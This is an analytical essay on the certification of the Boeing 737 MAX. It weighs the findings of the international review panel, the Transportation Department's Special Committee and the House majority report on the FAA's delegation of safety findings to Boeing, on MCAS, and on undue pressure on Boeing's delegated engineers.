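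Boeing's procedures also made it hard for unit members to speak to the FAA. A unit member with a question or problem had to try to resolve it inside the ODA before involving the BASOO's experts. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact only on technical matters, and only to better understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented. The unit member then had to send the ODA a summary of the conversation. A general worry about a design, such as MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, would not clearly have qualified. Even if it had, an employee who feared reprisal might have hesitated to contact the FAA, knowing that the company would hear about it.

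These barriers came partly from the design of the ODA programme. *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* (2019), a Seattle Times article republished by AviationPros, explained that under the older system, Boeing engineers acting for the FAA reported to technical counterparts at the agency. Under ODA they reported to Boeing managers, who relayed the results. But Boeing added some of the complexity itself. The panel observed that other ODA holders put everything their staff needed into one manual, whereas Boeing's referred readers to further internal documents.

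The panel recommended that unit members be able to talk openly with FAA engineers without fear of punishment. This would be a modest change to the programme, and Boeing's employees would still make the findings.

### Why compliance did not ensure safety

The panel's criticism of the certification process begins with the point that an aircraft can meet every rule and still be unsafe. Regulators write rules for the hazards they can foresee. As aircraft systems become more complex, they may interact in ways that nobody foresaw, which makes it more likely that no rule covers a particular danger.

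The panel distinguished complicated systems, in which effects are roughly proportionate to their causes, from complex ones, in which a small cause can have a very large effect. It thought that an airliner might be only complicated on its own but became complex once the crew was included. In the MAX crashes, one faulty sensor triggered MCAS and several misleading warnings, and the effect on the aircraft depended on how the pilots interpreted them. An engineer who checked the sensor, the software and the warnings separately could find each acceptable without considering what would happen if they went wrong together.

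According to the panel, Boeing's compliance documents presented each change separately and showed that it met particular regulations. Boeing also did most of its risk analysis one change at a time, and never assessed MCAS as a complete function. Its analyses were spread over several documents, and it had reused parts of the previous 737's safety assessment without examining closely enough whether they still applied. The panel did not object to using several documents, provided they were well organised and clearly recorded an analysis of the whole function.

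The panel also had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to record a design it had already chosen, and that Boeing therefore concluded that training and procedures were enough. A hazard assessment should influence the design, because the best response to a hazard is to remove it and the weakest is to train pilots to cope with it. The teams that designed each system also assessed its safety, and the panel could not tell whether an independent group at Boeing coordinated their analyses. Some Boeing engineers told the panel that the process emphasised meeting individual requirements, but not necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them.

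The panel found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules in deciding that an amended type certificate was enough and in choosing which standards applied. It was less sure that the aircraft met those standards. For example, it could not determine how Boeing had shown that the autopilot met the current rule, since the autopilot did not disconnect automatically when the stall warning activated. Boeing had also never assessed MCAS against a rule on designing for pilots' mistakes, although the MAX's certification documents implied that the rule applied to the whole aircraft. The panel asked the FAA to review several such items, and said that fragmented documents had made it hard to judge whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

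### The same problems without delegation

In 2001 an advisory committee's working group recommended changes to the main rule on system safety and its guidance, but the FAA had not made them by the time it certified the MAX. The panel complained that manufacturers could therefore rely on "geriatric guidance." An FAA engineer reviewing MCAS would have worked from the same rule and scattered guidance documents.

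FAA staff ran into these problems in work they had not delegated. The agency told Boeing it was concerned that pilots might need more training because of the combined effect of all the changes since the previous 737. Boeing replied that its earlier amended certificates set no precedent for considering cumulative effects, and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this reply on 26 January 2016, although it did not address the safety concern.

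The FAA's Flight Standardization Board evaluates the training pilots will need. The panel concluded that the board could not properly assess the training that MCAS called for, because the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual in early 2016. The board would not have known that its information was insufficient or what to ask, so keeping this decision within the FAA was little help.

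Delegation may still have made matters worse. The panel believed that the design of MCAS would probably have been safer if FAA engineers had been involved in certifying it. Those engineers do not depend on Boeing for their salaries and might have challenged its assumptions more freely. But the rules the panel criticized would need repair even if the FAA made every finding itself.

When Boeing redesigned MCAS after the crashes, the FAA delegated no findings of compliance to the company's ODA and brought in staff from other offices to help the BASOO. Boeing also wrote a single safety assessment covering MCAS and the systems connected to it, so reviewers no longer had to trace the function through several documents. The FAA and Boeing made these changes at the same time, so it is unclear from the redesign which change mattered most. The single assessment, at least, would have helped a member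 of the ODA unit as much as it helped the FAA.

### Did the panel say that the FAA "delegated too much"?

AVweb's *Review Panel* ran under a headline saying that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing, yet the article quoted the panel's statement that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety. The headline has some basis, since the panel wrote that the FAA had "extensively delegated" findings on the MAX and wanted the agency more directly involved in critical areas. One could fairly say that the FAA delegated more than it could oversee. But readers would probably take the headline to mean that the amount of delegation was excessive in itself, which the panel denied. The article is closer to the panel's view where it says that the FAA left too many decisions to Boeing "without proper oversight".

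Other outlets were more careful. FlightGlobal reported that the panel avoided judging ODA broadly, and AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) emphasised the FAA's limited involvement and the pressure on unit members. The panel wrote only of "conflicting priorities," but the article on AviationPros said the pressure came from managers who put cost and schedule first. That may be true, and the Seattle Times had its own earlier reporting to support it.

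Two weeks before the panel submitted its findings, Hart said that the US aviation system was "not broken", according to NDTV's *"System Not Broken" After Boeing 737 MAX Crashes* (2019). He was arguing against a complete overhaul and added that the system could be improved. The panel went on to make twelve main recommendations, including a revision of the rule for certifying changed aircraft, so his remark is poor evidence that the panel thought only Boeing was at fault.

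### Mainly a failure of design

Of the three diagnoses, the panel's findings best support a failure of design, both in the oversight of delegation and in the certification process. The FAA had too few experienced engineers overseeing delegation, and unit members had no easy way to reach them. The certification process did not require anyone to examine the aircraft as a whole. Better staffing would help with oversight, but it would do little to fix the certification process unless the FAA also changed its rules.

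The panel's review gives little support to the view that delegation is wrong in principle, but it did not test that view. It did find some failures of execution. Boeing violated its own instructions by relying on pilots as the main protection against MCAS hazards before trying to design those hazards out. It also failed to update documents when MCAS changed. Hart did not attribute the gaps in the FAA's knowledge to deceit. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the panel had seen many failures to communicate but "didn't find any intentional hiding of information." The members had reviewed Boeing's compliance records, so this is some evidence against deceit. But they had not set out to assign blame, and a company is unlikely to record in such documents that it is concealing something.

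In its response, the FAA deferred the broader questions about delegation. It said the recommendation on BASOO staffing and undue pressure concerned future certification policy and would require research by its new ODA office.

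## Why did the Transportation Department's Special Committee defend delegation?

The Special Committee defended delegation because it considered US aviation extremely safe, doubted that the FAA could do without industry's engineers, and found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process for the MAX. Its points about expertise and staffing are serious. But its main safety statistic leaves out both MAX crashes, and if Boeing and the FAA did follow the process, the crashes are a reason to distrust it.

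### Five experts with a limited brief

Lee Moak, a former airline pilot and union leader, and Darren McDew, a retired Air Force general, co-chaired the committee. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Aircraft Certification Committee Releases Findings & Recommendations to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2020) names the other members as Gretchen Haskins, Kenneth Hylander and David Grizzle, and describes the recommendations as unanimous. The committee met between June and November 2019 and reported on 16 January 2020.

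Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao had told the committee to review the certification process, not to evaluate the aircraft or "any of the assumptions used in the evaluations." Investigating the accidents was also outside its scope. Excluding the assumptions was a serious restriction, because Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were central to the approval of MCAS.

The committee called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory" and thought this had encouraged people to speak freely. That is plausible, since engineers may be more candid with a panel that isn't looking for someone to blame. But the committee depended largely on what people chose to tell it. The 22 entries on its list of presenters include eleven companies or trade associations and six unions, and none represents the victims' families.

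The approach was particularly unsuited to finding undue pressure on Boeing's unit members. According to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*, Moak told reporters that the committee had no specific examples of it, but acknowledged that the committee had no mandate to investigate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which is also on the list of presenters, had reported three months earlier that the FAA had formally found undue pressure at Boeing. The committee's lack of examples is therefore weak evidence that the problem was small.

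### The argument for keeping delegation

The committee did not set out its case as a formal argument, but it comes down to five premises.

1. US aviation is extremely safe, and the certification system has contributed significantly to that.
2. Engineers in industry know the latest technology better than FAA staff do.
3. The FAA has too few people to make every finding itself.
4. Boeing and the FAA followed the certification process for the MAX.
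5. Radical change could damage the collaboration and expertise that keep aviation safe.

The committee concluded that the FAA should keep its delegation system, which it called "solidly established, well controlled", and improve the process around it. It rejected the charge that delegation amounts to self-certification. It argued that unit members working under strict FAA oversight extend the agency's rigour to more people and so bring more expertise to each aircraft.

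### What the fatality rate leaves out

The committee's main evidence on safety was that the air carrier fatality rate fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. That rate excludes both MAX crashes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Reduce Aviation Fatalities* (2019) counts only deaths on US-owned commercial carriers, and it reports five such deaths in fiscal year 2019.

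The department's figures allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Its limit for the year was 5.9 deaths per 100 million people on board, or 53 deaths, which implies about 900 million people on board:

53 ÷ 5.9 × 100 million ≈ 900 million.

Adding the 346 deaths on the two MAX aircraft to the five that the department counted gives

351 ÷ 900 million ≈ 39 per 100 million,

or about 65 times the published rate. This is not a fair worldwide rate, because it adds deaths on foreign airlines without adding the many people who flew on those airlines safely. It does show that the figure of 0.6 depends on whose deaths the department counts.

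The Special Committee's main statistic covers US airlines, which are the wrong group for judging aircraft certification. A fatal crash of an Airbus flown by a US airline would raise the rate, but a fatal crash of a Boeing flown by a foreign airline would not. The committee itself observed that most US-designed aircraft are registered abroad, so the statistic doesn't measure how safely most FAA-certified aircraft fly.

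The comparison also starts from an unusually bad year. US airlines had 2.76 deaths per 100,000 flight hours in 1996, the highest rate of the 1990s, and 0.051 in 1997, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. Better certification cannot explain a fiftyfold drop in one year. The Transportation Department itself warned that a single accident could change its rate significantly.

Airline safety did still improve. US-owned commercial carriers had only 29 deaths in the seven fiscal years from 2013 to 2019, and Boeing's ODA operated throughout that period. Airlines can therefore be very safe under extensive delegation, whether or not delegation helps make them so.

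The committee also reported that US flight data showed no cases of runaway trim on the MAX, the malfunction that an MCAS failure was supposed to resemble. If the malfunction never happened on a US flight, the data cannot show whether American crews would have handled it better.

### Expertise and staffing

The committee's case for industry expertise is stronger. Unit members must have at least eight years of progressively responsible engineering experience, and Boeing had 1,399 of them when the committee reported (1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing). The FAA would struggle to hire that many people who know Boeing's aircraft equally well.

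With MCAS, however, Boeing had enough expertise. Its own engineers raised doubts about the single sensor in 2015, but those doubts never reached the FAA. This suggests that the FAA needs access to what industry engineers know, which is different from letting them make the finding. A defender of delegation could fairly reply that an FAA engineer who doesn't understand the technology will defer to the company anyway, but that is also an argument for giving the FAA better engineers.

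The committee said that the FAA's engineers could not take part in everything, but it qualified this claim by saying that the agency would fall behind without delegation "or a significant increase in technical resources". By its own account, then, more money was an alternative to delegation. The committee also thought that the FAA's funding might be insufficient but, as Aviation Week pointed out, it did not suggest that Congress provide more.

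A staff shortage is a questionable reason to trust delegation, because delegation depends on FAA supervision, which also takes staff. In a 2015 audit summarised in the committee's appendix, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a comprehensive way to decide how many people it needed to oversee ODAs. The committee endorsed the audit's call for better oversight tools, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's own description of the system as "well controlled".

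### If everyone followed the process

The committee found "good faith compliance efforts" by both Boeing and the FAA. It also judged that the FAA had appropriately decided how closely to involve itself in each certification plan. The committee based both judgements mainly on briefings, whereas the Joint Authorities Technical Review had examined Boeing's records.

The two reviews conflict less over the FAA than they seem to. The international panel thought more FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer. But the FAA had incomplete information, so it could have made a reasonable choice based on what it knew and still been less involved than the aircraft required. Read this way, "appropriately" describes how the FAA made its decision and has little bearing on whether the decision was good.

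Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the House Transportation Committee, started from the Special Committee's premise that everyone had followed the process but drew the opposite conclusion. In September 2020, Good Morning America quoted him as saying of the MAX, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe." Sam Graves and Garret Graves, two senior Republicans on the House committee, took a middle position. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), they agreed that the FAA had followed its process but said its decisions had rested on assumptions that the FAA and Boeing must now re-evaluate.

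A possible answer to DeFazio is a NASA official's observation, cited by the committee, that every complex safety system built by people will suffer malfunctions and human error. If a sound process occasionally lets a bad design through, one failure does not prove the process unsound. But this answer works best for an isolated slip, such as an engineer's mistake in reading a test result, which colleagues would normally have caught. The FAA's testing rules, by contrast, did not combine mechanical failures with pilots' errors, and that gap could have let through another aircraft with the same kind of weakness.

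The finding helps clear Boeing and the FAA of misconduct but reflects badly on the rules. Among the three diagnoses, it most directly weakens the case for a failure of execution and supports the case for a failure of design. It doesn't show that delegation was the part of the design that failed.

### Would a new type certificate have made the MAX safer?

The committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether requiring a new type certificate, instead of an amended one, would have brought more scrutiny or produced a safer aircraft. The experts all said no. Aviation Week explained that the flawed assumptions about pilots came with MCAS and had nothing to do with the MAX being a derivative of an older aircraft. Because MCAS was new, the review for the amended certificate had to cover it anyway, and reviewers for a new certificate would probably have accepted the same assumptions.

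This argument is persuasive about MCAS itself but less so about the equipment connected to it. With a new certificate, Boeing would have had to recertify every part, including the unchanged angle-of-attack sensors that the actual review left out. An engineer reviewing the sensors again might have asked which systems now relied on them, or might have only checked that they met the rules for sensors.

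The committee reported the experts' unanimous opinion but did not publish an analysis to support it. The people it interviewed included FAA and Boeing staff who had worked on the original certification. But the committee accepted part of the critics' case by recommending that reviewers consider how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft and how several changes together affect the crew.

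### The risk of dismantling the system

The committee warned against any action that would "systematically dismantle" certification and delegation. This caution is reasonable. If the FAA suddenly took back thousands of findings, the people assigned to make them might lack the time or knowledge to do it well. Delays could also keep safer designs out of service.

But the committee gave no example of a regulator that had become less safe after reducing delegation. The FAA could also take back safety-critical work without abolishing ODA, as it did when it delegated no findings on the redesigned MCAS. That was one urgent project, however, and it does not prove that the FAA could do the same for a whole airliner.

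### What the committee conceded

The committee's most important concession was that several assumptions about pilots' performance and training might no longer be accurate. Manufacturers design for an "average pilot" who does the right thing at the right time, but training differs between countries, and so does the average. FAA guidance also excluded errors of skill in flying by hand from the human factors assessments required of manufacturers, although MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand.

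The committee wanted manufacturers to analyse human error for every safety-critical function affected by a change, and to test failures with pilots typical of those at airlines. Aviation Week judged that if Boeing had allowed for crew errors when it assessed MCAS, it would have rated the failure of a single sensor as more hazardous and would probably have changed the design.

The committee also found that communication between Boeing and the FAA had sometimes been fragmented, and that no holistic assessment of the MAX's operational risk "was required, or presented". The FAA had not asked for such an assessment, and Boeing had not volunteered one.

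The committee was less consistent about undue pressure. It found that controls within the ODA protected unit members from the company's business interests, but also said that commercial priorities could conflict with safety and that "constant vigilance" was necessary. The controls it described included an anonymous online reporting tool and procedures for correcting the causes of problems. These may be good safeguards, but their existence does not show that employees use them or that managers respond. The committee recommended that the FAA and industry work together to address concerns about undue pressure, and that the FAA explain when unit members and its own specialists could talk directly.

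The Special Committee also acknowledged that the FAA had yet to implement many earlier recommendations for improving certification, because of "bureaucratic inertia or regulatory impediments." This weakens its case for gradual reform, since a system that is slow to adopt small improvements may need more than further recommendations of the same kind.

### Safety management systems

The committee's main remedy was to require safety management systems at companies that design and build aircraft. A safety management system is a formal, company-wide procedure for finding and controlling hazards. Before the company changes a design or a procedure, its staff identify what could go wrong, assess the risk and decide how to reduce it. They then check their assumptions against what happens in service. The system also makes particular people, up to the board of directors, responsible for these steps.

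Certification mainly checks whether a design meets each rule, while a safety management system assesses whether the design, procedures and training are safe together. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speed, a working system should have led it to reassess the hazards, whether or not a certification rule required it. The committee also wanted manufacturers to give airlines a summary of their safety assumptions, so that airlines could check those assumptions against experience. A summary for the MAX should have included a description of MCAS and how quickly Boeing expected pilots to respond to it.

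The FAA adopted a rule in 2015 requiring airlines to have safety management systems, but it had no such requirement for manufacturers. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, had extended its own standard to manufacturers from 2019. The FAA's *Response to Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) reports only 12 participants in the agency's voluntary programme for design and manufacturing, compared with 233 in the one for aircraft operations.

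FAA officials, trade associations and unions told the committee they saw benefits in the idea. Their agreement is encouraging, but it may also reflect how little the remedy changes existing arrangements. The manufacturer runs its own safety management system, so its employees still decide what counts as a hazard and how serious it is. If Boeing's staff had entered the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, the system would have helped only if someone had challenged that assumption.

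A safety management system can therefore add analysis that nobody was previously required to do, but it cannot make that analysis independent. It also changes the regulator's job, because FAA staff must judge whether the company's procedures find hazards. The committee recognised that overseeing an organisation takes different skills from overseeing an individual engineer, and recommended that the FAA train its staff in those skills.

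### How Congress, the families and the FAA responded

On the day the report was published, DeFazio said that 346 people had died "because the system failed" and that leaving ODA as it was would be irresponsible. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, welcomed the recommendations on staffing and human factors but said that the FAA's aircraft certification process itself needed repair (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *Chairs DeFazio, Larsen Release Statements on Newly-Released Report on Certification Process*, 2020).

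Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Chao the next day (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell to Chao*). She supported mandatory safety management systems and had already introduced a bill to require them, but she accused the Special Committee of defending "a system that is in clear need of improvement." She contrasted the Special Committee's findings on FAA involvement and undue pressure with those of the Joint Authorities Technical Review. She also objected that the committee had not addressed messages in which Boeing employees discussed a motive to minimise training for the MAX's new systems.

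Cantwell's objection about undue pressure is the most damaging, because the committee declared the controls adequate despite already published evidence that they had failed at Boeing. The messages also mattered to its finding of good faith. The committee had no power to investigate and could not be expected to uncover them, but once Congress had them, the committee had reason to state that finding more cautiously.

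Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House Transportation Committee, took the opposite view. He said the review "clearly dispels the narrative" that the certification system was broken and needed complete rebuilding, according to Ripon Advance. This fairly summarized the Special Committee's conclusion, but the Special Committee had not examined the evidence most likely to contradict it.

Some of the victims' families were angry. The father of a passenger killed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight said "pre-crash lobbyists" had written the report to defend the existing system (Creedy, 2020, *Bouquets and brickbats for Boeing special committee report*). The committee's press contact did have an email address at Moak's firm. Members' connections are a reason to check their reasoning carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

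In its April 2020 action plan, the FAA agreed to start making a rule on safety management systems for manufacturers, with a proposal due by December 2021 and two to four years allowed for the rulemaking. It was more hesitant about requiring manufacturers to consider errors of skill in manual flying, because this might seem to push them towards fully autonomous aircraft. It promised a broader study instead.

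The FAA welcomed the committee's endorsement of delegation and planned no reduction. It planned to issue two policy memos by December 2020, one on reporting undue pressure and one on communication between unit members and the agency, and then to revise its ODA procedures by the end of 2021. It assigned its new ODA office to address undue pressure and to oversee the review of limits on what ODA holders could do. Congress had created the office in 2018 partly to remove such limits, so the FAA was asking the same office to expand delegation and to protect it from abuse.

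In September 2020 Sam Graves joined DeFazio in introducing a bill that would "restore and enhance FAA certification authorities ceded to industry over time", according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020). Graves evidently did not think returning some authority to the FAA was the kind of dismantling the Special Committee had warned against.

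## What did the House committee's majority report blame?

The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing for designing a dangerous aircraft under commercial pressure and withholding information about it, and blamed the FAA for supervising the company too weakly to find out. Their most important evidence on delegation is a few cases in which members of Boeing's delegated certification unit knew of a problem and nobody told the FAA. In several of those cases, no rule required anyone to report it.

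### What the investigators could see

The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure began work in March 2019, within days of the second crash, and published their findings in September 2020. They gathered an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted about two dozen official interviews. They questioned Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme, Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, and Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety. Whistleblowers also came forward, and one supplied an internal Boeing survey about pressure on unit members.

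The international regulators had read Boeing's compliance records, and the Special Committee had relied mostly on briefings. The House staff could also read Boeing's emails, meeting minutes and design memos. An email may contain a worry that a colleague dismissed and that the company left out of the compliance documents it gave its regulator. But after 17 months, the staff still considered the Transportation Department's response to their requests slow and seemingly incomplete, so they may have learned more about Boeing's mistakes than about the FAA's.

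One reason for caution is that Democratic staff wrote the report for two Democratic chairs, one of whom, Peter DeFazio, had declared eight months earlier that "the system failed". The staff could pick the most damaging emails from a very large collection. But they also published many of the underlying documents and interview transcripts, and included several facts that help Boeing. The documents and testimony therefore deserve more weight than the staff's adjectives, such as "inexcusable".

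Republicans on the committee did not endorse the report. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, Sam Graves criticised the Democrats' investigation and said Congress would act if aviation and safety experts found that certification could be improved. Rappler reported that he and Garret Graves rejected the conclusion that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" and pointed to changes already in place. Deferring to experts is reasonable on technical questions, such as how MCAS should have worked, but less persuasive on who at Boeing knew what, because neither the international panel nor the Special Committee set out to investigate that.

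Boeing (2020) responded that it had cooperated fully with the inquiry and adopted many recommendations from outside reviews. The FAA said it would work with the committee on the improvements the report identified.

### Pressure, assumptions and concealment

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists five themes: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, "conflicted representation" by unit members, and Boeing's influence over FAA oversight. The first three are mainly charges against Boeing.

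The clearest evidence of commercial pressure is a 2011 contract in which Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as something pilots hardly needed to know about.

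The House staff criticised largely the same assumptions about MCAS that the international panel had already examined. They also compared the MAX with the military tanker, whose version of MCAS used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. On the MAX, the 2016 redesign raised the maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could repeat the movement.

The evidence of concealment varies in strength. About three hours after Boeing's programme leaders approved the MCAS redesign on 30 March 2016, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee's staff could not establish whether Forkner did. They also said it was difficult to tell whether Boeing's silence about MCAS was deliberate deception or poor judgement.

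### An "inherent" conflict of interest

The staff based their charge of "conflicted representation" on unit members' dependence on the company whose work they check. Any arrangement in which a manufacturer's employees make findings would involve the same dependence, so the staff seemed to be objecting to delegation in principle when they wrote of "inherent conflicts of interest".

Much of the majority report's explanation, however, is about how the ODA programme made the conflict worse than it had been under the older system of individual designees. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both told the Seattle Times that the older designees knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The FAA had routed unit members' questions through Boeing managers and advisers partly to reduce the number reaching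 its own specialists. This saved the agency time but made it depend on Boeing to pass on unit members' doubts.

The FAA already had reason to worry about this arrangement. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. The investigations had found that members of Boeing's ODA unit represented the company's interests instead of the FAA's. The FAA settled the cases for an initial $12 million, in an agreement that took effect in January 2016 and stipulated that the unit's two most senior people "will not advocate" for Boeing. The FAA could dismiss designees who failed in their duties, but it rarely did. In one case it took more than three years to drop an engineer whose work had raised concerns.

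### What unit members knew

The House staff call unit members "authorized representatives". The cases below run roughly in the order in which unit members became involved.

The first case is Boeing's 2013 decision to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system. Someone complained in the company's compliance database that "every new buzzword" meant the cost of changing manuals and training, and suggested dropping the name MCAS. The team kept the name for internal use. A unit member agreed to the plan, and the House staff found no evidence that this person told the FAA about it.

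Boeing disputed this account in a letter to the committee in September 2020, saying that the team had chosen to keep the name and that Boeing employees had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS and described it as new. The House staff accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS, sometimes as a new function, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But Boeing's letter left out the decision about what to tell outsiders. The case is weak evidence that Boeing hid MCAS, but good evidence of a conflict of interest, because a person acting for the FAA approved a description that colleagues had chosen partly to avoid more FAA scrutiny.

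At least four unit members knew that a slow response to MCAS had proved "catastrophic" in the 2012 simulator test. The result appeared in six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements between July 2015 and June 2018. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sharing those documents with the FAA and had not been required to.

The same document gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and called the response of more than ten seconds a "slow reaction time scenario". This wording could mean the testers delayed the response on purpose to see what would happen, although the House staff treated it as the pilot's actual reaction time. If the delay was deliberate, the test is weak evidence of how quickly pilots respond. Either way, the result would have shown the FAA how much the safety of MCAS depended on a quick response.

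In December 2015, a unit member asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". The answer was yes, but nobody passed the question to the FAA.

On a test flight on 13 June 2016, a Boeing pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept activating. A unit member questioned whether pilots could cope with this. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", and the FAA did not hear of the concern. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, as later happened on both accident flights.

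Two days after the test flight, an adviser to Boeing's unit members asked in an email what would happen if MCAS received faulty angle-of-attack data. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Advisers were part of the channel that was supposed to carry unit members' concerns to the FAA, so someone in the right position had raised the question. The emails show no sign of a threat, though pressure may have made colleagues more willing to believe that MCAS was safe. A regulator with direct access to the discussion could have asked for proof.

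The last case began after certification. The MAX was supposed to have an alert that warned pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing identified the problem in August 2017, and a unit member agreed to let the company postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

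The FAA later said that its safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to make it work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design. This is the clearest breach of a requirement among the cases, but the least relevant to how MCAS passed certification, because it was discovered five months after the FAA approved the aircraft.

The House staff acknowledged that not every case violated FAA rules or guidance. They were looking for failures and did not count how often unit members alerted the FAA, so a few cases among roughly 1,500 people cannot establish how often members stayed silent. The cases do show that the FAA could miss important warnings even when Boeing's own engineers had raised them.

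### The 2016 survey

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing reported the results of an internal survey that asked its unit members about undue pressure. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

The House staff described the 39 per cent inconsistently, writing in different places that these unit members "perceived" undue pressure, perceived "potential" undue pressure, or "said they had experienced" it. The "potential" wording is the most cautious and so the safest to rely on, because an engineer might see potential for pressure in a tight schedule even if no manager had ever interfered with a finding.

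Even with that wording, the survey was a serious warning. If almost three in ten respondents were worried about reporting undue pressure, the number of formal complaints would understate the problem. The survey also weakens the Special Committee's reassurance that controls within the ODA protected unit members. Teal and Leverkuhn told the House staff that they knew about the survey, but neither regarded undue pressure as a significant issue.

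But the survey cannot show that pressure changed any finding, including any finding about MCAS. The percentages may not hold for all of Boeing's unit members, because those who had felt pressure might have been more willing to respond, or more afraid to. The staff also offered no comparable survey from another company, so the figures do not show whether Boeing was worse than other manufacturers.

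The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed the FAA's safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020, and the results suggest that government employees felt pressure from industry too. In the Aircraft Certification Service, 56 per cent of respondents believed that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 people invited across the FAA's safety organisation responded, and they did so when the agency was under intense criticism over two crashes. Still, 71 per cent said their immediate manager supported safety, which suggests that the discontent was mostly with people higher up.

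The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's executive summary also says that 43 per cent of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much. Elsewhere, the staff reported that these respondents did not think the FAA delegated "appropriately". That complaint is broader, since someone could object to which work the FAA delegated, or how it chose designees, without wanting it to delegate less.

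### The late handover of the MCAS documents

The staff concluded that "excessive" delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight of the MAX. They cited the inspector general's finding that Boeing's share of the work grew from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, but the timing of the MCAS handover is more revealing.

The staff cited National Transportation Safety Board findings that the FAA at first kept responsibility for two safety analyses that covered MCAS. Boeing submitted the stabiliser analysis in November 2016. In December the FAA accepted it but delegated its approval to Boeing's ODA. In January 2017 the FAA rejected the analysis of the automatic flight controls because some information needed correcting, but at the same time authorised Boeing's ODA to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

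FAA reviewers found errors in the flight control analysis but let Boeing's employees decide whether Boeing had fixed them. The corrections may have been minor, but the FAA gave up its last check on a safety-critical document when little time remained to change the design.

### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

The fifth theme, Boeing's influence over FAA oversight, concerns decisions that FAA managers made against the advice of their own specialists. One involved the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. Fragments from an engine that breaks apart can cut through other parts of the aircraft, so FAA rules require manufacturers to minimise the danger. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that new engines on the 737 would require another review of the design's protection of the flight controls.

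In 2016 FAA managers proposed letting Boeing show that the MAX complied without changing its design. At least six specialists refused to agree, which led to a formal safety review. In January 2017 a panel of FAA engineers and managers found that the proposal did not meet the regulations' minimum level of safety, and the review board agreed. The manager who made the final decision nevertheless found that the FAA had followed its rules and procedures, and closed the matter. At least 18 FAA officials had recommended otherwise. The House staff described all 18 as technical experts, although their own count was 13 technical experts, four managers and one pilot.

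Another dispute involved the 787, whose wings had copper foil to spread the heat and current from a lightning strike. Boeing decided in 2018 to stop using some of the foil, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. The BASOO rejected the change on 22 February 2019 because its experts feared it would raise the risk of igniting the fuel. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. One FAA official told the staff that Boeing had gamed the system by going so far into production that a refusal would be very expensive. Bahrami replied that manufacturers could build whatever they wanted at their own risk, as long as they did not deliver it without approval.

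FAA managers are entitled to overrule their specialists, and a disagreement does not prove the managers wrong. On the rudder cable, the House staff complained that managers had not persuasively answered so many objections. The staff also described the decisions on the rudder cable and lightning protection as favours to Boeing. There is more support for this on lightning protection, where Boeing filed an appeal, than on the rudder cable, where the staff described no request from the company.

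Neither dispute is good evidence against delegation. In both, FAA specialists examined the design and objected, and FAA managers overruled them. If the FAA had abolished Boeing's ODA, the same managers would still have made the final decision. A regulator that cannot withstand a manufacturer's pressure will have trouble whether it makes the findings itself or supervises the people who do.

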